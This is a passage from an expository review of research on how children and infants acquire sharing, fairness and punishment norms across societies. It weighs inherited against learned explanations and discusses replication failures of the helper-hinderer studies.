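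Among children who saw the neutral video, local adults' choices began to predict children's choices at about age eight and predicted them reliably from about ten. In Pune and Tanna, however, older children shared less than adults did. Adults there disagreed about which video was correct, so children may have had no clear norm to learn. The youngest children also differed between places, and those in Berlin and La Plata were the least likely to share, although adults in those cities were the most likely to.

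House and colleagues showed the generous and selfish videos to children in six of the societies, leaving out Tanna and the Hadza for practical reasons. The videos had large effects, which can be written in terms of the odds of sharing (the chance of sharing divided by the chance of not sharing):

log odds after the generous video = log odds after the neutral video + 1.47

log odds after the selfish video = log odds after the neutral video − 1.00

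A child with a 30 percent chance of sharing after the neutral video would therefore have a 65 percent chance after the generous one and a 14 percent chance after the selfish one.

House and colleagues compared statistical models of how these effects developed, using weights that add up to 1 and measure each model's relative support. A model in which the effects changed with age in the same way in every society got 0.53, one in which they did not change with age got 0.45, and one in which they developed differently in each society got 0.01. So the evidence that children become more responsive to norms as they grow up is modest. The evidence that the response to the generous video grew with age was borderline, and the response to the selfish one did not reliably change.

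The evidence for a common timetable looks much stronger, but the comparison penalises complicated models, such as one with separate curves for each society. That model scored 7.4 points worse, with a standard error of 6.9. The children's ages also matter.

| Society | Children tested | Age of the youngest | Age by which the generous video had a reliable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin | 111 | 4.1 | 4 |
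| Phoenix | 176 | 4.0 | 4 |
| Pune | 155 | 4.1 | About 6 to 8 |
| La Plata | 133 | 5.0 | About 6 to 8 |
| Wichí | 87 | 6.5 | About 6 to 8 |
| Shuar | 58 | 6.6 | About 6 to 8 |

The youngest Wichí and Shuar children were six and a half, so nobody knows whether younger ones would have responded too. Children responded by age four in two of the four cities and only later in the other two. The 58 Shuar children were divided among three videos and their ages spanned almost nine years, so a sample this small would have been very unlikely to show a different pattern with age even if there was one.

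### Two kinds of unfairness

A child may share because she is kind, without caring whether the shares are equal. In *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies*, Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues (2015) separated kindness from concern for equality with a game for pairs of children. An experimenter sets out sweets for both children, and one of them chooses between two handles. According to the Harvard Gazette, the green handle delivers the sweets and the red handle tips them into a bowl, so that neither child gets any. Pulling the red handle therefore can't be generous. Children who refuse unequal divisions more often than equal ones show what economists call inequity aversion.

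The 866 pairs of children, aged 4 to 15, came from Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. In all seven countries, children began to refuse a division that gave them one sweet and their partner four. They did so by age four to six in the United States and Canada, but only by age ten in a Maya community in Mexico. Only children in the United States, Canada and Uganda also began to refuse a division that gave them four sweets and their partner one, and they did so several years later.

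Refusing the smaller share may have little to do with norms, since a child might just not want a rival to get ahead. *The ontogeny of children's social emotions in response to (un)fairness* points out that people also reject a poor share when their decision affects nobody else, perhaps from frustration at getting less than they could. Blake and colleagues thought refusing the smaller share might have deep evolutionary roots, partly because of studies of other primates, but the meta-analysis *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals* has since undermined that argument. Refusing the larger share is better evidence of a norm, since a greedy child would accept it, and this reaction varied most between societies.

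Blake and colleagues suggest several reasons for the variation. Children in Western countries may worry earlier about their reputation among other children, or see more equal treatment between strangers because their parents buy and sell in large markets. In Uganda, the schools' frequent contact with Western teachers and researchers may have influenced the children. These are guesses, because the experimenters did not measure what adults in each place considered fair. The age at which children refuse a larger share also varies within Western countries. Antfolk, Marklund and colleagues (2023) found in *No Signs of Inclusive Fitness or Reciprocal Altruism in Advantageous Inequity Aversion* that Finnish five-year-olds would already throw something away rather than take more than their share.

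### Asking people what is right

In *The emergence of cooperative behaviors, norms, and strategies across five diverse societies*, Amir, Ahl and colleagues (2026) used games about fairness, trustworthiness, forgiveness and honesty to test 413 children aged 5 to 13 in the United States, Canada, Peru, Uganda and among the Shuar. They also asked 163 other children and 86 adults what people ought to do in these situations. Children's behaviour and beliefs both tended to move towards their community's norms in middle childhood.

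The Shuar results show why it matters to ask about local norms. Duke University's *How Cultural Norms Shape Childhood Development* reports that Shuar children focused on not wasting resources, as their community thought they should. Refusing an unequal division wastes the sweets, so a Shuar child who accepts the larger share may be following a local norm. The children in Blake's study who took four sweets may also have been following norms that nobody had asked about.

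Forgiveness was an exception to this divergence. Children and adults in all five societies strongly agreed that people should forgive accidental mistakes. This surprised Katherine McAuliffe, who led the research, because her laboratory had found punishment to be common across societies, for example in *Across six societies children engage in costly third-party punishment of unfair sharing* (McAuliffe, Bangayan and colleagues, 2025). She suggests in Boston College's *The emergence of cooperation* that earlier experiments may have exaggerated people's desire to punish because they offered no alternative. The agreement could reflect an inherited tendency to excuse accidents, but societies could also have arrived at this norm separately, since people everywhere have accidents and want others to excuse them.

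Amir and colleagues also found that children followed one of three strategies: taking as much as possible, cooperating with people in general, or deciding whether to cooperate based on the partner. The mix changed with age and differed between societies. The estimates of local norms are rough, though, because there were only about 17 adults per society. If half of 17 adults endorse a rule, the margin of error is about 24 percentage points.

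### A failed prediction in the Congo Basin

Societies that differ in their norms usually differ in much else, such as wealth, climate and schooling. In *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms*, Lew-Levy, Maurits and colleagues (2026) reduced these other differences by studying two peoples who live in the same villages in the Republic of the Congo. Among the BaYaka, who forage, anyone may ask for part of what another person has, and the owner has to give it. The Bandongo, who fish and farm, treat food as family property, share with particular relatives and keep track of debts. The two peoples also exchange goods, such as honey for cooking pots, often through long-standing ties between families.

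Children see sharing within their own group from infancy but exchange with the other group mainly from adolescence. Lew-Levy and colleagues therefore predicted, in a plan they published in advance, that children would match adults earlier when sharing within their group than with the other group. They analysed the choices of 179 children and adults, who each either kept two candies or split them with an unnamed BaYaka or Bandongo person.

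The results did not support the prediction that sharing across groups matures later. The estimated probability was 43 percent for the Bandongo and 57 percent for the BaYaka, and the researchers had said they would count only a probability above 75 percent as support. They conclude that children acquire both norms in middle childhood.

Their data do not really establish this either. The model estimated that the youngest children shared 42 percent of the time and adults between 36 and 45 percent, so there was hardly any change whose timing could be estimated. On average, the estimated age at which children reached adult levels ranged from 11.5 to 13.3 years, but the uncertainty around each estimate ran from about 5 or 6 to 18 or older. In interviews, more children said they knew how to share within their group than across groups, and the difference grew with age. These answers fit the original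 prediction better than the game results do.

The game may also be a poor measure of these norms. BaYaka adults shared with another BaYaka person only about 40 percent of the time, although their everyday norms oblige them to share almost everything. Sharing candy with an anonymous stranger who will never ask for it isn't much like sharing with a neighbour. Lew-Levy and colleagues acknowledge that choices in the game are unlikely to reflect real sharing between people who know each other.

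Their interviews with 66 adults are more informative about how children learn. Among the Bandongo, 63 percent said they had learned to share within their group through instruction, while 77 percent of the BaYaka said they had learned by watching or imitating others. Bandongo rules have more conditions and may need more explaining. BaYaka families live closer together, so their children can see more sharing. But the adults had probably forgotten some of the teaching. No BaYaka adult mentioned learning by being sent to deliver food, though the researchers had watched children carry plates to other households every evening. A child who does this hundreds of times can learn a lot about who should get what.

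Another study of foragers fits the usual timetable less well. *Cooperation and partner choice among Agta hunter-gatherer children* describes a game in which 179 children in the Philippines, aged 3 to 18, could keep or give away five candies. Children shared more in camps where adults shared more, but age made little difference. Their own parents' generosity did not strongly predict how much they gave, so these children may have been responding to the camp as a whole.

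### A new neighbourhood

Older children can adjust their sharing within minutes. In *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms*, Schroeder, Darling and Blake (2025) tested 99 children aged nine to eleven from the Boston area. Each child divided 13 quarters with an unnamed child from their own neighbourhood, then watched a slideshow about an unfamiliar place called Neighborhood X. Half the children saw people return dropped money, wait their turn for the slide and clean up graffiti. The other half saw the same actors pocket the money, push in and spray-paint the wall.

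The children who saw bad behaviour also expected people there to be bad at things the slides had not shown, such as recycling. When they divided another 13 quarters with a child from Neighborhood X, they typically gave five, while those who had seen good behaviour gave six. The good slideshow did not make children more generous than they were at home, perhaps because they already gave away about half. The effect did not carry over to a later task in which children could help the experimenters, and children did not change their opinions about which behaviour was acceptable.

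Schroeder and colleagues interpret this as norm psychology at work. But the children may have thought of the litterers as outsiders, or wanted to punish them. A general-purpose learner who sees several people in a place behave selfishly would also expect the next person there to be selfish. The experiment included no children under nine, so it can't show that this flexibility first appears in middle childhood.

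Longer experiences have lasting effects. Schroeder and colleagues cite a trial in which a mentoring programme made children more prosocial, a difference still visible two years later. In another trial they cite, children randomly assigned to a preschool later preferred more equal divisions.

### Other explanations for the shared timetable

House and colleagues conclude that a universally developing psychology for responding to norms leads children in different societies towards different behaviour. Their results support this fairly well if "universally developing" means only that children everywhere become able to respond to norms. But the ability need not be inborn or specific to norms, because general learning could produce much the same curve.

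Suppose that four-year-olds everywhere have a 40 percent chance of sharing, and that each year they close 15 percent of the remaining gap between themselves and local adults. In one society 60 percent of adults share, and in another 20 percent do. After n years, the difference between the two groups of children is:

difference = 0.40 × (1 − 0.85ⁿ)

The groups differ by 11 percentage points at age six and by 25 at age ten. With 50 children of each age in each society, the standard error of the difference is about 10 points, so researchers would probably miss the difference at six and detect it at ten. They might conclude that something new happened in middle childhood, even though the children had been learning in the same way throughout. The age at which an effect becomes "reliable" depends partly on how many children the researchers test.

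This explains why children come to resemble local adults, but not why they follow a video about an unfamiliar game. A general learner would do that only if it had already learned that doing what adults call "right" tends to bring rewards. House and colleagues suggest that the youngest children in Berlin and Phoenix may just have been doing what they thought adults wanted.

Growing self-control could also contribute. Obeying the generous video means giving up a reward and obeying the selfish one doesn't, so better self-control should strengthen only the response to the generous video. This fits the results, in which the response to the generous video grew with age and the response to the selfish one, if anything, shrank, though neither change is certain. Amir's team found that children often knew they should be honest before they consistently were, and self-control might help them act on what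 they know. But it can't explain why societies diverge. If self-control were all that children lacked, they should have come to refuse the larger share in all seven of Blake's countries.

Margoni, Nava and colleagues (2026), in *Stable intuition and the rise of deliberative prosociality in childhood*, give evidence against the simplest self-control account, that small children grab sweets because they can't stop themselves. They had 537 Italian-speaking children aged three to ten play several games, either answering within ten seconds or waiting at least ten seconds before answering. Three-year-olds were more prosocial when they had to hurry. With age, delayed choices became more prosocial, while hurried choices showed no clear change. The measure is debatable because it counted accepting a stingy offer as prosocial. Still, most of the development seems to have been in deliberate thought,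 which fits Heyes's view that slow, explicit thinking about norms develops on top of earlier habits. However, an inherited norm system could also work through deliberate thought, and Margoni and colleagues say their experiment can't show whether the intuitions are inborn or learned.

Children in different societies could also share a timetable because their childhoods are alike in some ways. Children in Berlin, Phoenix and La Plata learn to read at similar ages because schools start teaching them at similar ages. Adults in many societies may likewise begin to expect more of children at six or seven, when they can do simple chores such as carrying a plate across the village. House and colleagues cite one finding that does suggest a special period. Children exposed to civil war between the ages of 7 and 12 became more egalitarian, while those exposed between 3 and 6 did not. But the younger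 children may also have understood less of the war, or had less contact with people outside the family.

Researchers could separate some of these explanations by changing the videos. An adult could tell some children that a tray is the "right" one and ask others to choose it as a favour. If both messages became more effective with age at the same rate, children would probably be growing more willing to please adults in general. If only "right" became more effective, the change would be specific to norms. Researchers could also test self-control by adding a pair of trays that each give the child one reward, so that sharing requires no sacrifice. If self-control explains the change with age, children's response to the videos should not grow with age for this pair.

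Even a response specific to norms need not be inherited, since Heyes also expects explicit thinking about norms to be specialised. To test whether it is inherited, researchers would have to separate the effects of age from those of experience. Where schools admit children by date of birth, for instance, two children born a few days apart may start school a year apart. Researchers could also compare children of the same age who had recently moved to a society with those who had grown up there, or record how often adults talked to each child about what is right. Responsiveness to a new norm should depend mostly on age if it comes from an inherited system that matures on schedule, and mostly on experience if children learn it from others.

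## How infants react to helping, hindering and unequal shares

By the time children are old enough to play a sharing game, adults have been correcting them for years. A six-month-old has had little correction and can't understand an explanation of a rule. If babies that young favour kind or fair behaviour, they have probably inherited some of the basis for it. The psychologist Kiley Hamlin uses similar reasoning in *Moral Judgment and Action in Preverbal Infants and Toddlers* (2013) to argue that part of the human moral sense may be built in.

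### Reaching and looking

Babies can't answer questions, so researchers study what they reach for and look at. After a baby watches a puppet show, an experimenter who doesn't know how each puppet behaved holds out two of the puppets, and the baby's reach counts as a choice. For babies too young to reach reliably, researchers place the puppets side by side and time how long the babies look at each. A third method, called violation of expectation, measures how long babies look at an event, on the assumption that they look longer at things that surprise them.

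All three methods have weaknesses. Babies tend to repeat movements they have just made, and *Examining the Robustness of Neural Correlates of Infants' Sociomoral Evaluations* (Soleimani, Tan and colleagues, 2025) notes that critics therefore doubt how much a single reach reveals. Looking is even harder to interpret, because a long look counts as liking in one kind of test and as surprise in another. *Core Moral Concepts and the Sense of Fairness in Human Infants* (Surian, Parise and Geraci, 2025) describes an experiment in which babies saw a fair and an unfair sharer while they heard praise or scolding. Fifteen-month-olds looked longer at the unfair sharer when they heard praise, and 13-month-olds did so when they heard scolding. The researchers took the first result to mean that the babies noticed a mismatch, and the second to mean that they noticed a match. Both interpretations may be right,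 but a theory that fits either result is hard to refute.

### Helpers and hinderers

Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom published the best-known experiment in 2007. Babies aged six and ten months watched a climber try and fail to get up a steep hill. In some scenes a helper pushed the climber up, and in others a hinderer pushed it down. Most babies then reached for the helper. They also preferred the helper to a neutral character and the neutral character to the hinderer, so they seemed both to like helping and to dislike hindering. Hamlin and Wynn later found similar preferences with other puppet shows. In one, a puppet tried to open a box while a second puppet helped and a third kept the box shut, and 75 percent of nine-month-olds chose the helper. In another, one puppet returned a puppet's ball and another took it away.

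Other laboratories have often failed to get these results. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, tried the box version twice and failed to replicate the result both times. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers*, repeated the hill experiment with detailed advice from Hamlin, and 16 of their 32 babies chose the helper. Studies this small can't settle much, because even if 58 percent of babies preferred helpers, nearly a quarter of studies with 32 babies would find 16 or fewer choosing the helper.

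ManyBabies, a network of laboratories that run the same experiment together, therefore organised a much larger test. Lucca, Yuen and colleagues (2025), in *Infants' social evaluation of helpers and hinderers*, published their plan in advance and tested 1,018 babies aged 5½ to 10½ months in 37 laboratories on five continents. They could include 567 of the babies in the analysis. Overall, 49.34 percent preferred the helper, about what one would expect from random choices. Meta-analyses, which pool many studies, had put the figure between 58 and 68 percent. With several hundred babies, the margin of error is about five percentage points, so the new result is hard to reconcile with even the lower estimate, at least for the hill experiment at these ages.

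Hamlin, who co-wrote both the original study and the replication, still thinks that babies prefer helpers. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, acknowledge the failures but argue that the preference is robust across the whole literature because it has appeared with many kinds of characters, actions and measures. In their own online experiment, 11-month-olds looked more at a puppet that returned a ball than at one that took it away. This is some support, but these babies were older than any in the ManyBabies sample, saw a different show and did not have to reach. Pooling older studies can also exaggerate an effect if researchers tended not to publish disappointing results. The preference may be real in some settings, but it is too fragile to be strong evidence about what humans inherit.

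### What else could draw babies to the helper

Even when babies choose the helper, they may not be judging its behaviour. Scarf, Imuta and colleagues (2012), in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association*, pointed out that the original videos contained conspicuous events unrelated to helping. For example, the climber bounced after it reached the top, and babies may simply like bouncing. When the climber bounced only after the hinderer pushed it down, babies could come to prefer the hinderer.

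Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, replied with experiments comparing the influence of bouncing with that of the climber's gaze direction, and concluded that babies prefer helpers when the climber looks towards its goal. This would require babies to recognise what the climber is trying to do. Woo (2023), in *Infants and toddlers leverage their understanding of action goals to evaluate agents*, considers a third possibility, that babies take bouncing as a sign of happiness and like whichever character is associated with it. Babies who did this would be responding to an emotion, without needing any view about helping.

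Liking whoever goes with happiness is an association, which general-purpose learning can produce. Benton and Lapan (2022), in *Moral masters or moral apprentices*, give a connectionist account of babies' evaluations. Connectionist models are networks of simple units that learn by strengthening or weakening the connections between them, and they can start without any concept of good or bad. Such a model can show that learning could produce a preference for helpers, but to show that it does so in babies, researchers also need to know what babies have experienced. Vanderbilt University's *Benton leads study on infants' understanding of causal action* (2023) describes Benton's plan to test an associative theory with babies aged 4, 7 and 11 months. That study is about how babies learn what people and objects can cause, which is only one part of understanding help.

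In two further experiments by Woo and colleagues, 11-month-olds watched puppets that acted out of character in one scene out of five. Suppose a baby learns in the simplest way, updating a puppet's value by half of each prediction error, starting from 0 and counting a helpful act as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0. A puppet that helps four times and then hinders ends with a value of 0.47. A puppet that hinders once and then helps four times ends with 0.94, because recent acts count for more. Such a baby should favour a mostly helpful puppet more strongly if its lapse came first. But the babies showed mixed signs of a preference when the lapse came last and none when it came first. This counts a little against the simple learning rule. It also counts somewhat against the idea that babies form firm judgments of character, since one lapse in five was enough to confuse them. However, the difference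 could be due to chance, because the three experiments included only 141 babies in total.

Some researchers have used brain recordings to find out what kind of processing lies behind babies' choices. Jean Decety and Jason Cowell recorded electrical activity from the scalps of children aged 12 to 24 months. They found a difference between the left and right frontal areas that they interpreted as an urge to withdraw from hindering, although the children did not reliably reach for the helper. They described early morality as an interaction between the brain, behaviour and the social environment, so they did not treat the brain response as proof of an inborn judgment. Later recordings have not consistently shown this pattern. Soleimani and colleagues looked for it in 6- and 12-month-olds who had watched the box show, and did not find it at either age.

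They did find a difference in the P400, a brain response that researchers associate with social perception, but none in a response associated with general attention. Two earlier studies with the hill show found the same combination. But the P400 was larger for hinderers in this study and larger for helpers in one of the earlier ones, so the meaning of the difference is unclear. A baby who had merely learned to connect one puppet with happy endings might also perceive the two puppets differently as social beings. The recordings are therefore better evidence against the bouncing explanation than against learning.

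Babies may also use helping to infer who cares about whom. In one experiment in *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* (2026), a helper helped three characters equally often, but when it had to choose, it helped the second over the first and the third over the second. The researchers then tested whether babies expected it to help the third over the first. A baby can rank relationships this way without thinking that anyone ought to help.

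### Equal shares at four months

Experiments on fairness mostly measure how long infants look at a scene. In a typical one, a cartoon animal hands out strawberries to two others. Surian and colleagues report that babies and toddlers generally look longer when the shares are unequal. They don't look longer when a screen is removed to reveal unequal amounts that nobody handed out, so they aren't just reacting to an uneven picture. They also don't prefer an agent that moves things symmetrically towards lifeless objects.

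The earliest evidence comes from four-month-olds, who one study found expect equal shares. In another study, by Alessandra Geraci and Luca Surian, they favoured a character that tried and failed to share equally over one that tried and failed to share unequally. Older babies seem to connect fairness with other behaviour. Ten-month-olds expected a character to share equally if they had seen it help someone, but not if they had seen it hinder. Nine-month-olds were surprised when an onlooker hit the fair sharer with a stick rather than the unfair one.

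Surian and colleagues propose that these reactions come from a core concept of justice. Core concepts are early and possibly inborn ideas, such as those of object and number, on which later learning builds. The concept of justice would include impartiality, an agent who is responsible for the outcome, an obligation to each person, and conflicting claims. The reviewers acknowledge that babies' sensitivity to obligation still needs stronger evidence, and that nobody has shown that conflicting claims affect babies' judgments of fairness. They describe the evidence for their proposal as "neither unequivocal nor conclusive" and call for replications in many laboratories. These are more urgent because the hill experiment failed to replicate, and especially because two of the three reviewers ran one of the four-month studies.

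Almost all the babies in this research have come from Western, industrialised countries. The only published study of babies in small-scale societies compared babies aged 12 to 20 months from Sweden with Kikuyu and Samburu babies from Kenya. Swedish babies looked longer at unequal shares, Kikuyu babies looked equally long at both, and Samburu babies looked longer at equal shares. If longer looks mean surprise, the Samburu babies expected inequality. This seriously challenges the view that all babies expect equal shares, unless they have that expectation at four months and experience changes it by their first birthday.

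### What a baby has had time to learn

A baby who is awake nine hours a day has had about 1,100 waking hours by the age of four months and about 2,700 by ten months. For much of that time somebody has been feeding her, picking her up or bringing her things she wants, so she has had plenty of opportunity to learn that people who help are pleasant to have around. Between six and nine months, babies also begin to take turns with each other, as *Eight-month-old infants' behavioral responses to peers' emotions* explains. By their first birthday they help and hit people more and more often, and their families respond with strong encouragement and disapproval, according to Dahl and Srinivasan (2026) in *Moral Development*. A ten-month-old's liking for helpers is therefore poor evidence that the preference is inherited, even if the finding turns out to be reliable.

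Equal shares are different because a four-month-old has probably seldom watched anyone divide things between two other people, and nobody scolds her for taking too much. If she still expects equal shares, that would be the start of a good poverty-of-the-stimulus argument. She might, however, have learned something simpler, such as that people who attend to one companion usually turn to the other next. The equal-shares result is the strongest evidence for the nativist side, but it needs independent confirmation.

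### Why an expectation is not yet a norm

A baby may expect equal shares without thinking that anyone is obliged to share equally. Longer looking at unequal shares need not signal disapproval, since babies also look longer when an object seems to pass through a wall. An expectation about what people usually do is closer to a descriptive norm than to a prescriptive one. Surian and colleagues accept that babies' expectations about reward and punishment are only weak evidence of a sense of obligation, because people also hit those they merely dislike. Stronger evidence comes from 17-month-olds, who expected a leader to step in when a member of the group took more than a fair share, but did not expect this of an ordinary member.

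In *A Developmental Perspective on the Origins of Morality*, Dahl and Killen (2018) argue that infants and toddlers do not yet judge acts as morally right or wrong, although some of their behaviour resembles that of older children. Dahl and Srinivasan call babies' preferences precursors of morality. They think morality emerges by about the third birthday, when children protest at wrongdoing, show guilt and explain that hitting is wrong because it hurts. If so, children have been praised and scolded for many months before they make their first clear moral judgments.

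A core concept of justice would also differ from the innate mechanism Sripada and Stich propose. Their mechanism acquires whatever rules the local group enforces, whereas a concept of justice favours particular rules from the start. Babies could have either without the other, so showing that they expect fairness would not show that they have a norm database.

### Experiments that could decide

A large study of whether four-month-olds in both Kenya and Europe expect equal shares would help distinguish inheritance from learning more than another helper study would. If babies in both places expected equal shares at four months and differed only later, the best explanation would be an inherited starting point that culture modifies. If Samburu four-month-olds had no particular expectation, learning would be the simpler explanation for the later differences.

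To find out why some babies prefer helpers, researchers could have the climber cry after reaching the top and laugh after sliding to the bottom. Babies who prefer whichever character they associate with happiness should choose the hinderer, while babies who judge by the climber's goal should choose the helper. Researchers could also fit babies with head-mounted cameras and train a connectionist model on what they see and hear. If the model learned to predict equal shares from four months of ordinary family life, the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument would fail.

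To test specifically for a sense of obligation, Surian and colleagues suggest comparing babies' reactions to acts that adults consider obligatory with those to generous acts that go beyond duty. Suppose a baby sees one puppet keep a toy that belongs to someone else and another decline to give away its own toy. If both events are equally familiar and leave the other character equally sad, a baby who reacts more strongly to the first may have some idea of what is owed.

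## Why people comply with norms and punish violations

A baby who looks longer at unequal shares shows only that she expects equal ones. For a norm to last, people also have to want to follow it, and some have to object when others break it. Sripada and Stich think the motivation to do both comes with any norm a person has stored, whereas Heyes thinks people acquire it through ordinary learning.

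### How an act can become its own reward

Heyes's example of a learned motive is the Victorian child who comes to enjoy standing up whenever an adult enters the room. The child feels her legs straighten and sees the room from higher up just before the adult smiles, so these sensations take on some of the smile's value, much as the sound of a tin opening becomes exciting to a cat. Psychologists call this conditioned reinforcement. Because it depends on the setting, the child enjoys standing up when an adult walks in but not standing up in general.

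Heyes distinguishes intrinsic motivation from habit. A child who stands out of habit gets up automatically and would find it hard to stop if someone told her to, whether or not she likes standing. She has an intrinsic motive only if she enjoys it.

The simple rule for reinforcement learning shows how quickly such a motive could form. Suppose the value of the sensations starts at 0, a smile counts as 1 and no smile as 0, and the child corrects the value by a fifth of each prediction error. After ten smiles, the value is about 0.89. If the adults then stop smiling, it falls to about 0.10 after ten more risings. So in the simplest version a learned motive fades when the rewards stop, yet many people keep their childhood manners for decades. Occasional smiles would help, since the value would stay near the proportion of risings that earn a smile. Habit could also take over. And Heyes thinks that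 guilt and shame, which children learn to feel with other people's help, allow people to punish themselves when nobody else does.

These additions are plausible, but they make the theory harder to refute. Researchers could test it by studying people who move to a place where nobody cares about one of their old customs. If the motive to comply comes with the stored rule, it should last about as long as the rule does. If it depends on past rewards, it should fade, and sooner for customs people had practised less.

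### Disagreement as an error signal

Some evidence for a learned motive comes from brain scans of people finding out whether others shared their opinions. In a 2009 study by Vasily Klucharev and his colleagues, disagreement about the attractiveness of faces produced a brain response resembling the prediction error in reinforcement learning. Participants with a stronger response were more likely to move towards the group's opinion later. A more recent study that Heyes cites compared learning which of two options a group preferred with learning which of two boxes earned points. Both depended on the same mechanisms involving dopamine, a chemical messenger that helps the brain learn about rewards.

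These findings are good evidence that people use general-purpose learning to adjust to a group. They are weaker evidence about obligation, because people aren't obliged to find particular faces attractive. Any inherited norm system would also have to work through the brain's reward circuits to get people to act, so activity in those circuits doesn't rule out such a system.

Jordan Theriault, Liane Young and Lisa Feldman Barrett use prediction error to explain the feeling of obligation, which they call the "sense of should". They start from the idea that the brain constantly predicts what will happen next and that errors use up energy. Other people are hard to predict, but they become easier to predict if one does what they expect. A man at a funeral, for example, can predict how the other mourners will treat him much better if he wears a dark suit than if he wears swimming trunks. People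 therefore learn to avoid violating others' expectations, and they feel pressure to meet them even when they have no punishment to fear.

This theory explains how an arbitrary custom could feel binding without any inherited mechanism for norms. But predicting that someone will do something is different from requiring them to do it. Everyone may predict that a notorious liar will lie again, but he presumably feels no duty to do so.

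### The feeling of obligation

In their commentaries on Heyes's article, Birch and Theriault both objected that she said far too little about feelings. Birch thinks people feel an emotional pressure to follow a norm, and he invented an example about a contract to evoke it in readers. If this pressure feels different from wanting a reward or fearing a scolding, a theory of norm psychology should explain why.

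Heyes admits the neglect and calls herself "a psychologist of thinking rather than feeling". She considers it an open question whether obligation feels different from desire in every culture. But she refuses to define norm psychology by the feeling of obligation, because complex feelings are hard to study even in adults, let alone in babies and other animals. Unlike Birch, she notices only a general discomfort at being torn in cases like his contract, similar to what she feels when she can't decide whether to switch supermarket queues.

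She is right that two academics' introspection can't settle the matter, and a science of norms probably needs a definition based on behaviour. But if careful studies find the feeling of obligation across cultures, her theory still has to explain it. The example of the Victorian child doesn't help much, because that child enjoys standing up, whereas people often feel obliged to do things they don't enjoy.

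The psychologist Michael Tomasello (2019) connects obligation with working together. He argues that when two people depend on each other in a joint task, each feels pressure from the "we" they have formed, not only from their own goals. For example, someone who lets go of one end of a heavy table lets down the partner carrying the other end. He thinks people extend this feeling to their whole cultural group but not to outsiders. If so, obligation grows out of a human capacity for shared activity, which is close to the middle position that Schmidt and colleagues defend.

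The philosopher Daniel Kelly thinks humans have a psychological system dedicated to norms, but he sees no convincing case yet that it has its own motive. In Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations*, he notes that most discussions trace the motives behind norms to several more basic sources, though he doesn't rule out a special one. This concession matters because an inherited norm system without its own motive would mainly connect new rules to old feelings such as disgust, fear and pride, and conditioned reinforcement can also make such connections.

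### When a toddler objects

Children start objecting to other people's mistakes very young. In 2008, Hannes Rakoczy, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello reported experiments in which an adult taught two- and three-year-olds a simple game. A puppet then joined in and made a mistake. In a control condition, the puppet did the same thing in a context where it was not a mistake. Both age groups protested or corrected the puppet more when it had made a mistake, and the three-year-olds did so more explicitly. Researchers call this normative protest. In later experiments by Schmidt and others, three-year-olds who had seen an adult do something only once protested when someone else did it differently, and 18-month-olds corrected people who did not act as others had.

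Heyes offers a simpler explanation for the children's protests, which seem to show that they understand there is a right way to play. On this account, a girl who sees an adult put a block in a box expects to see the same thing again. When the puppet puts it somewhere else, she experiences an unpleasant prediction error. She also expects to miss the approval that usually follows when things go the adult's way. She has learned that "pushy words" such as "No!", "Stop!" and "must" tend to change what other people do, so she uses them to get the familiar action back, without needing any idea of a rule. Heyes adds that a child who has watched one person do something once, without comment, has hardly any evidence that a norm exists.

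Schmidt and colleagues answer that many of the experiments controlled for how familiar and regular the actions were. Toddlers will defend an unusual use of an object if it is correct in a game of pretend. They also consider who owns something, whether the players have agreed on a rule, and whether the offender belongs to their group.

Some of this selectivity could still come from general learning, because what is familiar depends on the context. A child can learn that the block goes in the box during this game but can go anywhere at other times. It is harder for Heyes to explain why children protest more when they believe the offender acted freely, since an unexpected action should be about as surprising either way. This suggests that children care about what the offender intended, which goes beyond tracking frequencies and rewards. But people also consider intentions in many situations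 that don't involve norms, so the finding supports the middle position more than an inherited norm system.

Heyes proposes an experiment to test whether children protest a puppet's "wrong" action because they understand rules or because of familiarity and reward. Researchers would first either make the "wrong" action as familiar to the children as the "right" one, or reward the children for doing the opposite of what an adult did. If protest comes from familiarity and reward, children should protest less in the first case, and in the second they should object when the puppet copies the adult instead. If it comes from understanding rules, neither change should make much difference.

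However, the reward condition has a flaw. Children who were looking for norms might take an adult's rewards as a sign that the rule of this game is to do the opposite, and their protests would then reverse too. A machine that dispensed stickers would make a better test because it would reward the children without seeming to approve of anything.

### Protest and punishment in different societies

In a 2022 study, Patricia Kanngiesser and her colleagues tested whether children in eight societies protest when others break rules. As McAuliffe and colleagues describe it, children aged five to eight watched peers break the rules of a game about sorting blocks by colour or shape. Children in all eight societies intervened. In small-scale societies they were more likely to give an order, such as "no", than to mention the rule or use a word like "should". Children in large-scale societies showed no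 such difference. Heyes would expect this variation if children learn what to say about violations from local conversation, but a nativist can say that children everywhere detect violations and learn only different ways to complain about them.

Objecting requires little effort, so researchers have also asked whether children will give something up to punish. In *Social norms and cultural diversity in the development of third-party punishment*, House, Kanngiesser and colleagues (2020) tested 603 children aged 4 to 14 from six of the societies in their earlier study of sharing. Each participant received three tokens worth small rewards and learned that another child had either kept two tokens or split them evenly with someone. The participant could give up one token to take one away from the other child. Before deciding, participants watched a local adult say that it was good to punish selfish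 children, that it was good to punish generous ones, or that either was "ok".

By age nine or ten, children in Berlin, La Plata, Phoenix and Pune who saw the neutral video reliably punished selfishness more than generosity. With only 32 Shuar and 61 Wichí children, the results for those two groups were too uncertain to show a difference. From about age eight, the videos influenced how children in La Plata, Phoenix and Pune punished selfishness, but they had no detectable effect in Berlin or among the Shuar and the Wichí.

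Children did not become reliably more willing to punish generosity anywhere in the study when an adult recommended it, although they had correctly answered a question about what the adult had called good. House and colleagues suggest that the children were already sure that punishing generosity was wrong. This counts against the idea that children absorb whatever rule an adult presents, which Sripada and Stich also doubted. The children could have inherited their resistance to this rule, or they could have learned it, since few adults scold children for sharing.

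House and colleagues again attribute these results to a universal norm psychology. In their study of sharing, the statistical model that did best had the same pattern of development in every society. But this time, a model that allowed societies to differ received almost all the support. This doesn't show that punishment develops differently in each society. The competing models did not include society as a factor, so even a difference in how much children punished overall would have counted against them.

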